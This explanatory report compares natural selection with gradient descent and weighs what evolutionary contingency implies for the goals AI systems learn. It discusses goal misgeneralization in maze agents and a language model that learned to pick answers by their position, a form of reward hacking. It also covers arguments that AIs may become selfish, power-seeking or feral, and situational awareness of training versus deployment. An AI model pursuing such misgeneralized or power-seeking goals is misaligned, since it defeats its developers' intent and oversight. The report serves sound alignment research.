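# Where the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent breaks down, and what that means for predicting AI goals

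## What are natural selection, gradient descent and evolutionary contingency?

Natural selection is the change in a population's heritable traits that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent is the procedure used to train nearly all present-day AI systems. A computer measures a system's error on some data, calculates how that error changes with each of the system's adjustable numbers, and changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Both processes produce complex, working things by accumulating small changes, without anyone drawing up a design, so a number of writers on AI use evolution, which is older and better studied, as a guide to training. Some of them start from evidence that evolution would turn out differently if it ran again, and infer from it which goals AI systems will end up with. That inference depends on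 the two processes being alike, and they differ in several ways that affect it.

### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles. In the 1978 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes, the members of a species differ from one another; the differences are partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. When all of this holds, the population usually changes from one generation to the next. (Usually, because selection can also hold a population still, for instance when each of two variants does better the rarer it is.)

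Finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major went through one such round in 1977. The medium ground finch eats seeds, its beak varies in size from bird to bird, and chicks tend to inherit their parents' beaks. A drought struck, and the birds soon ate up the small, soft seeds, leaving mostly large, tough ones. The smaller finches with weaker beaks died, as PBS recounts, while the larger ones cracked the hard seeds and lived to breed. Average beak size was about 9.2 mm before the drought and about 9.7 mm after it, according to the Open University. The average rose because large-beaked birds became the parents of a larger share of the next generation, and no bird's beak had to grow. Heavy rain in 1983 then favoured plants with small seeds, and *Fluctuating selection* reports that within a few years beaks were more or less back to their original size.

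Fitness is the expected number of descendants a variant leaves, relative to its competitors. For organisms that reproduce without sex, one generation of selection comes down to

p′ = p × w / w̄

where p is the variant's share of the population, w is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A variant that makes up 10% of the population and leaves 20% more descendants than the rest will make up 0.10 × 1.2 / 1.02, or about 11.8%, of the next generation.

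Real populations stray from that expectation. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) lists four basic processes in evolution. Mutation (random change in the genes) and recombination (the reshuffling of genes, for example between two parents) produce new variants. Selection, the only systematic process of the four, and genetic drift determine which variants last. Drift is random change in the frequency of variants, and it is stronger in small populations. Even an excellent mutation begins in a single individual, which may die young for unrelated reasons.

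### Gradient descent

A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models have billions of them or more. To train a network, developers choose a loss, a number that measures its error on the training data, and then apply the same rule over and over:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

In gradient descent, the new weights equal the old weights minus the step size (η) times the gradient of the loss (∇L). The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Subtracting it changes all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

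A model with a single weight w and loss (w² − 1)² gives a simple example of gradient descent. The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump in between, and its gradient is 4w(w² − 1). If w starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the gradient is −1.5, so the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.65. The next steps give about 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, and the weight settles at 1.

Calculating the loss over a whole training set at every step would take far too much computation, so developers use a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and draw a new one for each step. Each step therefore goes only roughly downhill. Sampling the mini-batches and setting the starting weights both require random numbers, which a computer generates from one initial number, the random seed. Two runs with the same seed give the same network, provided that the software and hardware also perform the arithmetic in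 exactly the same order. A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the data, the architecture or the loss function.

In pretraining, a language model receives a huge amount of text and assigns probabilities at each point to what comes next. The loss is high wherever the model gave the actual continuation a low probability. The pretrained network can continue almost any kind of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions or carry out tasks.

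In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in a setting such as a video game, a conversation or a piece of software, and a scoring rule assigns the results a number called the reward. Gradient steps then make the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould framed the question of evolution's repeatability in the way biologists still do. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, such as the seas that left the Burgess Shale, a Canadian bed of animal fossils some 500 million years old, then erasing everything that happened since and letting the tape run again. He expected a different living world each time and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear in even a million replays. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo,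 2015) summarizes his reasoning. The Cambrian period had a wide range of animal body plans, only a few of them survived, and Gould could find no obvious superiority in the survivors. If extinction worked like a lottery, a slightly different draw could have removed *Pikaia*, a small animal that Gould placed near the root of the vertebrates, and left a world with no fish, birds or people.

Biologists call this property contingency: the dependence of an outcome on chance events or on earlier history, so that a rerun could end differently.

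Simon Conway Morris, whose work on Cambrian animals had inspired Gould's, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Life's Solution* (2003), as the National Center for Science Education describes it, he argued that the hallmark of evolution is convergence, the arrival of separate lineages at the same outcome. For example, dolphins, many fish and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have streamlined, spindle-shaped bodies. Orgogozo cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that separately evolved organs for detecting light. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds that flight arose at least twice among the theropod dinosaurs, and perhaps four times, and concludes that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes him as saying that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." On this view, accidents affect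 the route much more than the result.

A list of convergences, however long, cannot show how repeatable evolution is, because it leaves out the lineages that met the same conditions and evolved differently. Orgogozo points out that biologists tend to miss these lineages because they pick striking similarities first and look for the shared environment afterwards. Blount and colleagues give the example of woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, which both live by digging grubs out of wood but have quite different anatomy for doing it.

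Whether an outcome would recur also depends on how specifically it is described. "A streamlined swimmer" is a broad description and "*Homo sapiens*" is an extremely specific one, so Gould and Conway Morris could both be right about their favourite examples. The same difficulty arises when asking whether an AI's goals would recur on a second training run, since "seeks reward" is a much broader description than "seeks high marks from this particular grader". Biologists have since run small replays of evolution in the laboratory, mostly with microbes.

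### Chance, history and path dependence

Gould's thought experiment has two versions. In some passages of *Wonderful Life*, the outcome changes "even from an identical starting point", while in others the replay begins with "an apparently insignificant jot or tittle" altered. The philosopher John Beatty separated the two ideas, and experimenters now measure them separately. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes chance as making populations diverge through random differences in which mutations arise and succeed. Chance therefore explains why replicates with the same starting point differ, while history covers differences caused by different starting points or earlier stages.

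The outcome of a process can depend on its history even if nothing in the process is random. In the earlier one-weight example, gradient descent without mini-batches always ends at 1 if it starts from 0.5, and at −1 if it starts from −0.5. The starting point determines which of two equally good solutions it reaches. If the loss were w², which has only one minimum, gradient descent with a sensible step size would end at 0 from every starting point.

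Biologists picture evolution on an adaptive landscape, where position stands for genotype and height for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, while gradient descent moves a network downhill, toward lower loss. Blount and colleagues explain that on a smooth landscape with one peak, selection eventually drives a population to that peak wherever it starts. On a rugged landscape with many peaks, the outcome depends more on where the population started.

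Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, points out that an outcome can be very sensitive to its starting point and still be practically certain, if the process was sure to stay on the course it had begun. Wong thinks it odd to call such an outcome contingent, and proposes that a claim of contingency should give the probability of the outcome within a stated range of scenarios. Stating the range is useful even if one rejects this definition. "The goals of AI systems are contingent" could mean that they vary when a developer changes only the random seed, or that they vary between companies with different data, architectures and reward schemes. The second claim might well be true while the first is false.

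In machine learning, the usual term for contingency is path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to details of the training process. Evolutionary biologists use the phrase too, and *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* treats it as a synonym for contingency. The term covers several properties that need not occur together, such as variation between seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the training set-up. Runs with different seeds practically never finish with the same weights, but this does not by itself show path dependence, because very different sets of weights can give the same output for every input. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections does not change what the network computes. Training is path dependent if the finished models behave differently, and the most important differences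 are in situations that training did not cover.

### What a goal is, and why training data can leave it open

Here, a system's goal means what it steers towards across situations, including situations unlike those in its training. Those unfamiliar situations make goals hard to predict. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. An agent that headed for the cheese and one that headed for the corner would make the same moves in all of those mazes and earn the same reward, so the reward did not favour either. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, navigating the mazes as well as before.

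This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from incompetence, where a system does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar setting, and better skills do not fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a system plans ahead with a wrong idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate model of the world could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure as arising even though feedback was correct throughout training. The mouse, for example, was rewarded for reaching the cheese and for nothing else.

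Langosco and colleagues give a more precise meaning to the claim that a mouse in a video game "pursues" a corner. They compare two explanations of what the system does after training. One treats it as an agent that acts to maximize some reward, which may or may not be the intended one. The other treats it as a device that carries out a fixed rule. The system counts as misgeneralizing its goal when it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Because the test concerns only behaviour, a system can meet it whether or not it has anything inside that resembles a human desire.

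Including a few training mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not settle which goal the agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation non-distinguishing when every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, so training in it never counts against corner-seeking. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, and each maze yields at most one unit of reward. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 of average reward. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.001 of it, it could produce the corner-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than training's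 margin of error, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly after training.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training would produce it. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce the wrong goal when that goal is simpler to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent guidance. A fixed corner is presumably easier to learn than the appearance of cheese. Language models have the same weakness. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained on questions where the right answer was always A, and that learned to choose answers by their position.

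Even if the data leave two goals open, the inductive bias may favour the same one in every run. The misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues observed, for example, was consistent across several random seeds. But in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze whose target the agents could recognize by either its colour or its shape. They found that changing only the seed could change which feature an agent followed.

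## What do people infer about AI goals from the contingency of evolution?

People who argue from evolution to AI goals usually make one of three claims, and they often switch between them. The first, variation between runs, is that if a developer repeated a training process, the new system would have different goals. The second, mismatch with the objective, is that the goals a system learns will differ from what training rewarded. The third, distance from human values, is that those goals will be unlike the ones humans evolved.

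An AI's goals could vary between training runs, differ from what the developers rewarded, or be unlike human goals, and each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose developers train an AI to divide money among people, and give full marks both for splitting it equally and for giving more to the poorest. One run might produce a system that aims for equality, and another a system that aims to help those most in need. The goals vary, but training rewarded both, and plenty of people hold each of them. Now suppose that only equal splits earn marks, and that in every training case the people who receive an equal split say thank you. Every run might then produce a system that aims to be thanked. That goal is the same across runs and common among people, but it is not what the developers rewarded. Finally, suppose that the developers reward only payments that read the same backwards,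 such as $121, and that every run produces a system with exactly this goal. The goal is the same across runs and matches what the developers rewarded, but no human society has ever cared about it.

If every run converges on the same unwanted goal, a developer cannot avoid it by retraining with a new random seed, but what researchers learn about the goal by examining one system will hold for the rest. If goals vary between runs, retraining might produce a better one, but tests on one system are weaker evidence about the next.

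Evidence that evolution would turn out differently on a rerun directly concerns only variation between runs. Using it to argue for mismatch or distance requires further premises, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

### Humans and reproductive fitness

The usual evolutionary argument for mismatch is that natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet humans use contraception. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes this as the main argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

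In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares defends the title's claim with a thought experiment. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at the enjoyment's original job, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would accept. Soares would refuse, and he expects that most readers would too. He separates this claim from the more controversial one that the future would go badly if AIs valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness. He also separates it from the claim that minds do not generally arrive at niceness, which is close to what this report calls distance from human values. His argument does not depend on how reruns of evolution would turn out, because humans would be an example of mismatch even if every rerun produced them.

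Some critics think the argument fails on its own terms. They point out that selection favours the spread of inherited traits and that most people want descendants who resemble them, so human goals are at least partly in line with fitness. A stronger urge to reproduce might even have left fewer people alive today, if it had crowded out the activities that led to industrial civilization. They also argue that genes could hardly specify a brain that wants something as abstract as fitness in every environment, so selection's failure to produce one is weak evidence about gradient descent, which adjusts the network itself.

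The point about industrial civilization is the weakest of these, since nobody knows how to test it. The critics' simpler point about evidence is hard to answer. Twenty years ago a loose analogy may have been the best available guide to AI goals, but researchers can now train systems and watch what they do in unfamiliar situations. The critics accept only a limited conclusion from evolution, that a process can select for one thing and produce things that pursue another. Langosco and colleagues showed this without any biology when they trained maze agents that ran to the corner and ignored the cheese.

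### The argument from primate history

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument for distance from human values, which they give in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book. It goes roughly like this:

1. Our ancestors competed with one another and formed alliances, so those who could predict what others would think and do had an advantage.
2. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain of its own. Natural selection took a shortcut and used that brain as a model, in effect pretending to be the other individual.
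3. The pretence leaked into the pretender's own feelings. People therefore wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe, and something like this leak lies behind empathy.
4. Friendship grew out of the need for allies, and romantic love out of mating patterns. These feelings blurred together into a general kindness because they evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to reason out explicitly what the feelings now do for them.
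5. Minds with a different ancestry could have met the same needs in other ways.
6. An AI does not begin with a humanlike brain that it could use as a model of humans, and its training consists of predicting text and solving artificial problems.
7. So an AI will not, by default, end up with human kindness, friendship or empathy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that evolution could have taken other paths. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them precise instincts about kinship, so that they favoured a relative who shared 50% of their ancestry over one who shared 12.5%, and never any warmth towards strangers. *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay by Soares, lists other ways an agent can win allies, such as building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read,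 or merging with them outright. Even agents that adopt some of their partners' aims can differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they mind. Soares expects that if a very different mind differed from ours in these details, humans would not recognize the result as niceness.

In experimenters' terms, this argument is mainly about history, meaning different starting points, and much less about chance. Even if primates with those brains and that social life became kind in every replay, the argument would be just as strong, because an AI starts from somewhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that reruns would vary. They write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that evolution, run twice from about the stage of jellyfish, would almost certainly not give the same results. They also stress accidents of culture, such as the part that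 Christian belief in the equality of souls played in ending slavery. But their conclusion about AI doesn't depend on these claims.

The story about empathy is a guess, as its proponents acknowledge, and *Against empathy-by-default* disputes a central part of it, the claim that empathy follows automatically from the general design of mammal brains. The essay argues that my being happy and someone else's being happy are not very similar situations, and that brains attach different feelings to partly similar situations all the time. If this is right, human empathy needed something more specific than feelings about ourselves carrying over to other people. That would undermine the story but give little reason for optimism about AI, since an AI would presumably lack the more specific thing too.

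A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* raised a better objection, which is that how a trait arose is a separate matter from how hard it is to build. Somebody who understood how human minds produce concern for others could try to build the same mechanism into an AI without recreating the accidents that first led to it, such as DNA, food shortages or tribes. So the contingent origin of kindness doesn't show that it is out of reach for AI. The objection doesn't refute the more modest conclusion that kindness will not appear by default, and the mechanism is still poorly understood. Yudkowsky and Soares note that biologists are still testing guesses about how these feelings evolved and have no complete theory.

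Soares also worries about what happens after training. An AI might notice that its niceness applies only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human in that position might decide to extend the niceness to people far away, while the AI might resolve the inconsistency by dropping it. The same commenter replied that an agent which already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid resolutions that removed it. The reply seems right, but it assumes that training has already produced fairly robust altruism.

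### When a difference from evolution strengthens the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the objection that training is not evolution, and they use the difference as a premise. In *Deep Differences*, they argue that our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and that genes for actually being a good friend were a simple way to look like one. Natural selection strongly favours simple solutions, partly because everything it builds has to pass through a small genome. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without making the model a good friend. They conclude that gradient descent would probably not produce human values even in an environment exactly like that of early humans.

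A single difference between evolution and training can therefore weaken one claim about AI goals and strengthen another. For instance, if gradient steps are less random than mutations, that is a reason to expect less variation between training runs. But a more reliable process might also give every run the same goals, far from anything humans value. A critic who lists differences between the two processes has to say which claim each difference affects, and whether it weakens or strengthens that claim.

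Yudkowsky and Soares use a similarity between training and evolution to argue that an AI's goals won't match what it was trained for, and a difference to argue that those goals will be far from human ones. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different features. The similarity is that both processes blindly adjust inner workings until the outward behaviour meets some standard, and the difference is that only evolution works through genes. But the more weight Yudkowsky and Soares put on the differences, the less they can use the size of the mismatch in humans to predict its size in AI.

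A larger range of possible solutions also does not by itself make genuine friendliness improbable. Its probability depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent retains some preference for simple solutions.

### Do values come from competition?

AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that human values are much less arbitrary than this. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge considers a future in which vast numbers of AIs compete and no single one takes control. Many people fear that such competition would strip away every value that does not help an AI survive and spread. Millidge answers that the same kind of competition produced humans, with all their values.

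A group whose members cooperate becomes far more powerful than individuals who fight one another, so competition favours whatever holds groups together. Affection ties an animal to others that will help it when it is in trouble. Anger leads animals to punish those that break the terms of cooperation, and envy leads them to resist large differences in power. Curiosity and play are simple ways of exploring. Many other animals have versions of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Human societies developed more abstract values from these drives, such as justice and duty, and language models learn these concepts well because human writing is full of them.

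Game theory supports part of this. Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other agent does. Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the other agent cooperates until its partner cheats, then cheats in every later round. Always cooperating gets an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) points, while always cheating gets 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well whenever δ is 0.5 or more.

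Millidge sets several conditions for cooperative values to evolve. Agents need to remember one another, because repeated meetings don't help otherwise. They also need roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with one another, decent communication, and limited computing power. The last condition matters because Millidge regards a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" as a summary that saves agents from repeating many calculations about when stealing backfires. An agent that could do the calculation afresh each time would not need the rule. Millidge acknowledges that AIs might not meet several of these conditions. Some may be far more powerful than others, they may merge instead of trading, and they may be able to calculate the best moment to cheat.

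Commenters raised many objections to the transcript. One thought that evolution could have given a tool-using, social omnivore instincts as different from ours "as a crab leg is from a mouse leg" and still gotten it to reproduce. Another noted that affection can mean anything from associating certain companions with food to a detailed set of rituals, feelings and loyalties. Competition might well produce the simple association every time but the human version hardly ever. The debate between Gould and Conway Morris has the same ambiguity.

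The most serious objection is that cooperating because it pays is different from caring about someone. In the game above, an agent that cooperates only for the payoff will turn on its partner as soon as δ drops below 0.5. The commenter who made this objection recalled a childhood habit of asking a parent for rides, which disappeared almost as soon as it stopped being useful. Human friendship is sturdier because evolution made people value their friends for their own sake. Other commenters asked whom the cooperation would include. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead, and humans' treatment of weaker species is not encouraging.

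A reply in defence of the talk conceded that competition can produce goodness but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans. Those concessions remove most of what would have been reassuring. Millidge is right that human values have identifiable causes, but Yudkowsky and Soares name causes too, including the need for allies, and a trait can have causes and still be contingent. The two sides disagree about how many other arrangements would have worked equally well. Competition of this kind also acts on AIs that already have values from training, though it might determine which values a population of AIs keeps.

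Starting from the same idea of competition among AIs, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023: natural selection will favour selfish, power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that competition alone tells us very little about whether AIs will become selfish. AI development may well satisfy Lewontin's three principles, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. When they wrote, people decided which AI systems to copy, change or withdraw, and GPT-4 was not competing in the wild to produce its own successor. Breeders selected animals for centuries without understanding genes, so the selection of AI systems is not blind just because neural networks are hard to understand.

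Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons. They agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. Their criticism concerns blind selection for selfishness and doesn't address the argument from primate history. But it does apply to Millidge, because as long as developers and customers choose which AIs succeed, competition among AIs will favour whatever those people select for, which may or may not be cooperation.

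### Convergent, given what?

Some of this disagreement comes from treating contingency as something a trait has or lacks. One proposal from alignment research instead treats it as a relation between traits. A trait X is contingent on an earlier trait Y if X would not have arisen in a lineage whose ancestors lacked Y.

Trees show how convergence can depend on an earlier event that may have happened only once. Tall, woody, long-lived plants with trunks have evolved many times, but all of them are vascular plants, which have special tissue for carrying water and food. Biologists think vascular plants arose only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees are therefore highly convergent among vascular plants, but might never have appeared if vascular plants hadn't evolved. Similarly, the dolphins, fish and ichthyosaurs that converged on a streamlined body all started with a backbone. Squid,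 which also hunt in the sea but have no backbone, look quite different.

The answer also depends on how we define a tree. If a tree must have growth rings, tree ferns and coconut palms don't count, and trees are contingent on seed plants, a narrower group that arose later.

Whether a goal is convergent for AIs, then, depends on the conditions. Running to the corner was convergent across several random seeds when the cheese was always in the corner of the maze. Yudkowsky and Soares think that kindness arose in creatures that had primate brains, lived in tribes and weren't intelligent enough to calculate every favour. Millidge thinks that cooperation arises among agents of similar power who meet repeatedly. These two views hardly contradict each other. The remaining dispute is over which of the conditions AIs will meet, and whether the resulting cooperation would count as kindness.

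Asking what a trait depends on can also show where to intervene. Someone who wanted to prevent trees 425 million years ago would have done better to stop vascular plants from spreading than to pull up every tall plant. The proposal's example for AI is situational awareness, a system's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. This ability may depend on learning from the results of its own actions. That is only a conjecture, and acting on it would have a serious drawback, since it would rule out reinforcement learning.

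However, the tree example is weak evidence that vascular plants might never have arisen. They arose only once, but the first ones may have spread so quickly that they left no room for a second origin. In that case, even if vascular plants were inevitable, they would arise only once in each replay of evolution. A single origin is then about as likely if the trait was inevitable as if it was a fluke, so it barely favours either view. Many independent origins, by contrast, are strong evidence of convergence. The case for contingency is stronger if biologists can also point to a chance event that made the outcome more likely, such as the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs and allowed mammals to diversify.

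Humans are also the only example we have for estimating how often species come to care about all sentient beings. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the true share is closer to 1% or 90%.

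## How contingent have evolution experiments turned out to be?

Humans evolved only once, but the gut bacterium *E. coli* can go through more than 2,000 generations a year, and researchers can grow it in many identical flasks at once. They can therefore restart evolution from the same point and count how often it ends in the same place. Most of their results fall somewhere between Gould's view and Conway Morris's. Populations in the same conditions usually become about equally well adapted to them, but through different mutations, and they often end up with different abilities in other conditions.

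### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Suppose a biologist lets one population of strain A and one of strain B evolve in the same broth, then scores their growth at 10 and 14. Strain B may have started with better prospects, or its population may have had luckier mutations. Testing three populations of each strain would help show which. If the A populations all score 10 and the B populations all score 14, the variation is due to history. If the three populations of each strain score 10, 12 and 14, it is due to chance. In either case, if all six populations started at 5, the rise in their average from 5 to 12 measures adaptation, the improvement that selection produced across all the populations.

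Smaller designs can't separate the three. Many replicates of strain A alone would show the effect of chance, but not the effect of the starting point. One population from each of many strains could show that outcomes differ, but not whether the strains or chance caused the differences. A single run from a single starting point, which is all that the history of life provides, can't even show whether outcomes vary.

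Travisano and colleagues used the full design in 1995. They took bacteria from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski had begun in 1988 with 12 identical populations of *E. coli*, in a broth containing a little glucose. After 2,000 generations, they picked a clone from each population, founded three new populations from it, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for another 1,000 generations. Blount and colleagues recount that the founders differed widely in fitness on maltose, because each had adapted to glucose differently, and that their descendants rapidly became more alike. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that the differences shrank but did not disappear.

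### The same function from different mutations

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) applied the design to single proteins, including some that last existed hundreds of millions of years ago. Human cells contain two related proteins, MCL-1 and BCL-2, that help regulate when a cell destroys itself. Both bind strongly to a partner called BID, but only MCL-1 also binds strongly to another partner, NOXA. The team compared the sequences of many modern relatives to infer the sequences of these proteins' ancestors, then made the ancestral proteins. The common ancestor bound both partners, and BCL-2's lineage lost the ability to bind NOXA early in animal evolution.

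The team started from six proteins, two human and four ancestral. Three bound both BID and NOXA, and were selected to stop binding NOXA while still binding BID. The other three bound only BID, and were selected to start binding NOXA. The researchers put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria, and engineered the bacteria so that a virus could reproduce well only if its protein bound the right partner. A virus whose protein bound an unwanted partner produced mostly non-infectious offspring. Four replicate populations of each starting protein evolved for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

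All 24 populations evolved the binding behaviour the team had selected for, but mostly through different changes in sequence. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and 100 new amino-acid states rose above 5% frequency in at least one population. Of these, 73 appeared in a single population, and only four arose in more than one replicate from more than one starting protein. Two populations with the same starting protein differed, on average, in 78% of the states they had acquired. For populations with different starting proteins selected for the same task, the average was 92%.

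Xie and colleagues also measured genetic variation, as the probability that two randomly drawn copies differ at a variable site. Chance made this probability about 30% higher between replicates than within them, and different starting points raised it by another 80%. The two effects multiply, so together they made it about 2.4 times as high. The starting point mattered more the longer the starting proteins had been evolving apart. For the two human proteins, whose lineages separated before the last common ancestor of all animals, the effect of the starting point was about three times that of chance.

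Large populations, strong selection and high mutation rates probably made these results more repeatable than natural evolution. But a protein in an animal cell has to work with many partners, which could leave it fewer options than it had in the experiment. Xie and colleagues also write that no earlier study had enough replicates from several starting points to measure both chance and contingency, their word for the effect of history. They overlook Travisano and colleagues, who had done this, although nobody had yet done it with ancient proteins and the functions those proteins gained or lost in nature.

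### What fitness alone can hide

Chance hardly mattered in a much larger experiment that Smith and colleagues ran on whole bacteria. They began with four natural strains of *E. coli*, two of which shared only 57% of their genes. The differences between the strains represented deep history. To represent shallow history, the team made three variants of each strain by adding one of three mutations that had been beneficial in Lenski's experiment. The four original strains and 12 variants each evolved for 2,000 generations on four diets, with three replicates per diet, for a total of 192 populations.

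With one exception, the researchers found no significant effect of chance on fitness. Deep history had a significant effect on final fitness on every diet, and on two diets it contributed more than adaptation did. Much of this effect came from differences that were there from the start, but on three of the four diets deep history also significantly affected how much each population improved. Neither the strains' family tree nor the foods they could use reliably predicted its effect. The researchers found a link in three of the 48 combinations they checked, roughly what one would expect by luck, though each test had little statistical power.

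Xie and colleagues found a large effect of chance because they counted amino acids, whereas Smith and colleagues, who measured fitness, found almost none. If Xie and colleagues had recorded only whether each population reached the target binding, they too would have found no effect of chance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that different genetic changes can produce the same fitness, so outcomes should look more convergent in fitness than in genes or metabolism. They also expect that chance would have mattered more in a longer experiment, because replicates would have accumulated different mutations.

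### Epistasis

Epistasis, in which one mutation's effect depends on which others are present, is the main reason that history matters in these experiments. Suppose that mutations A and B each raise fitness by 10%. Without epistasis the effects multiply, and a bacterium with both has 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the original fitness. Selection favours whichever mutation is still missing, so every large population eventually gets both, regardless of which came first. But if A and B solve the same problem, and having both is no better than having one, a population that has either mutation gains nothing from the other. Two populations can then have the same fitness, 1.1 times the original, with different mutations.

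Karkare, Lai and colleagues describe a case much like this in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021). *E. coli* digests lactose using a set of genes called the *lac* operon. A repressor protein keeps these genes off until lactose is present, and a mutation that disables the repressor leaves them on all the time. In the experiment's ancestral strain, this mutation cut the delay before growth resumed in fresh lactose broth from 5.00 hours to 3.87. The mutation is common and very useful, yet after 8,000 generations with lactose at least part of the time, it was undetectable in eight of 24 populations.

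Bad luck couldn't explain why the mutation had taken over in only half of the real populations, because it took over 91.5% of the time in simulations with far smaller populations. So the team inserted it into the evolved bacteria to test its effect. It was still beneficial in the 12 populations where it had taken over, but it was useless or harmful in the eight that lacked it, reducing fitness in lactose by an average of 7%. Those eight had evolved another way to shorten the delay. Bacteria from both groups now resumed growth after 2.96 hours on average and had the same fitness.

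To test for epistasis, Xie and colleagues took sets of mutations that had produced the desired binding in one starting protein and put them into another that had faced the same selection. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed, and the one that worked was between the two most similar proteins.

Epistasis can also make populations more alike in fitness. Among close relatives, beneficial mutations often help a fit bacterium less than an unfit one, a pattern called diminishing returns, so those that start behind tend to catch up. Smith and colleagues saw diminishing returns in 15 of 16 comparisons among variants of the same natural strain, but not between different strains. This helps to explain how populations can converge in fitness while their genes diverge, and why distant relatives catch up less reliably.

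### The bacteria that came to use citrate

The best-known example of contingency in the laboratory comes from Lenski's 12 populations. Their broth has always contained citrate, the acid in orange juice, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this accidental excess to a 1950 recipe for isolating certain mutants with penicillin, which later laboratories copied without reducing the citrate. *E. coli* can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, so it went unused for about 15 years.

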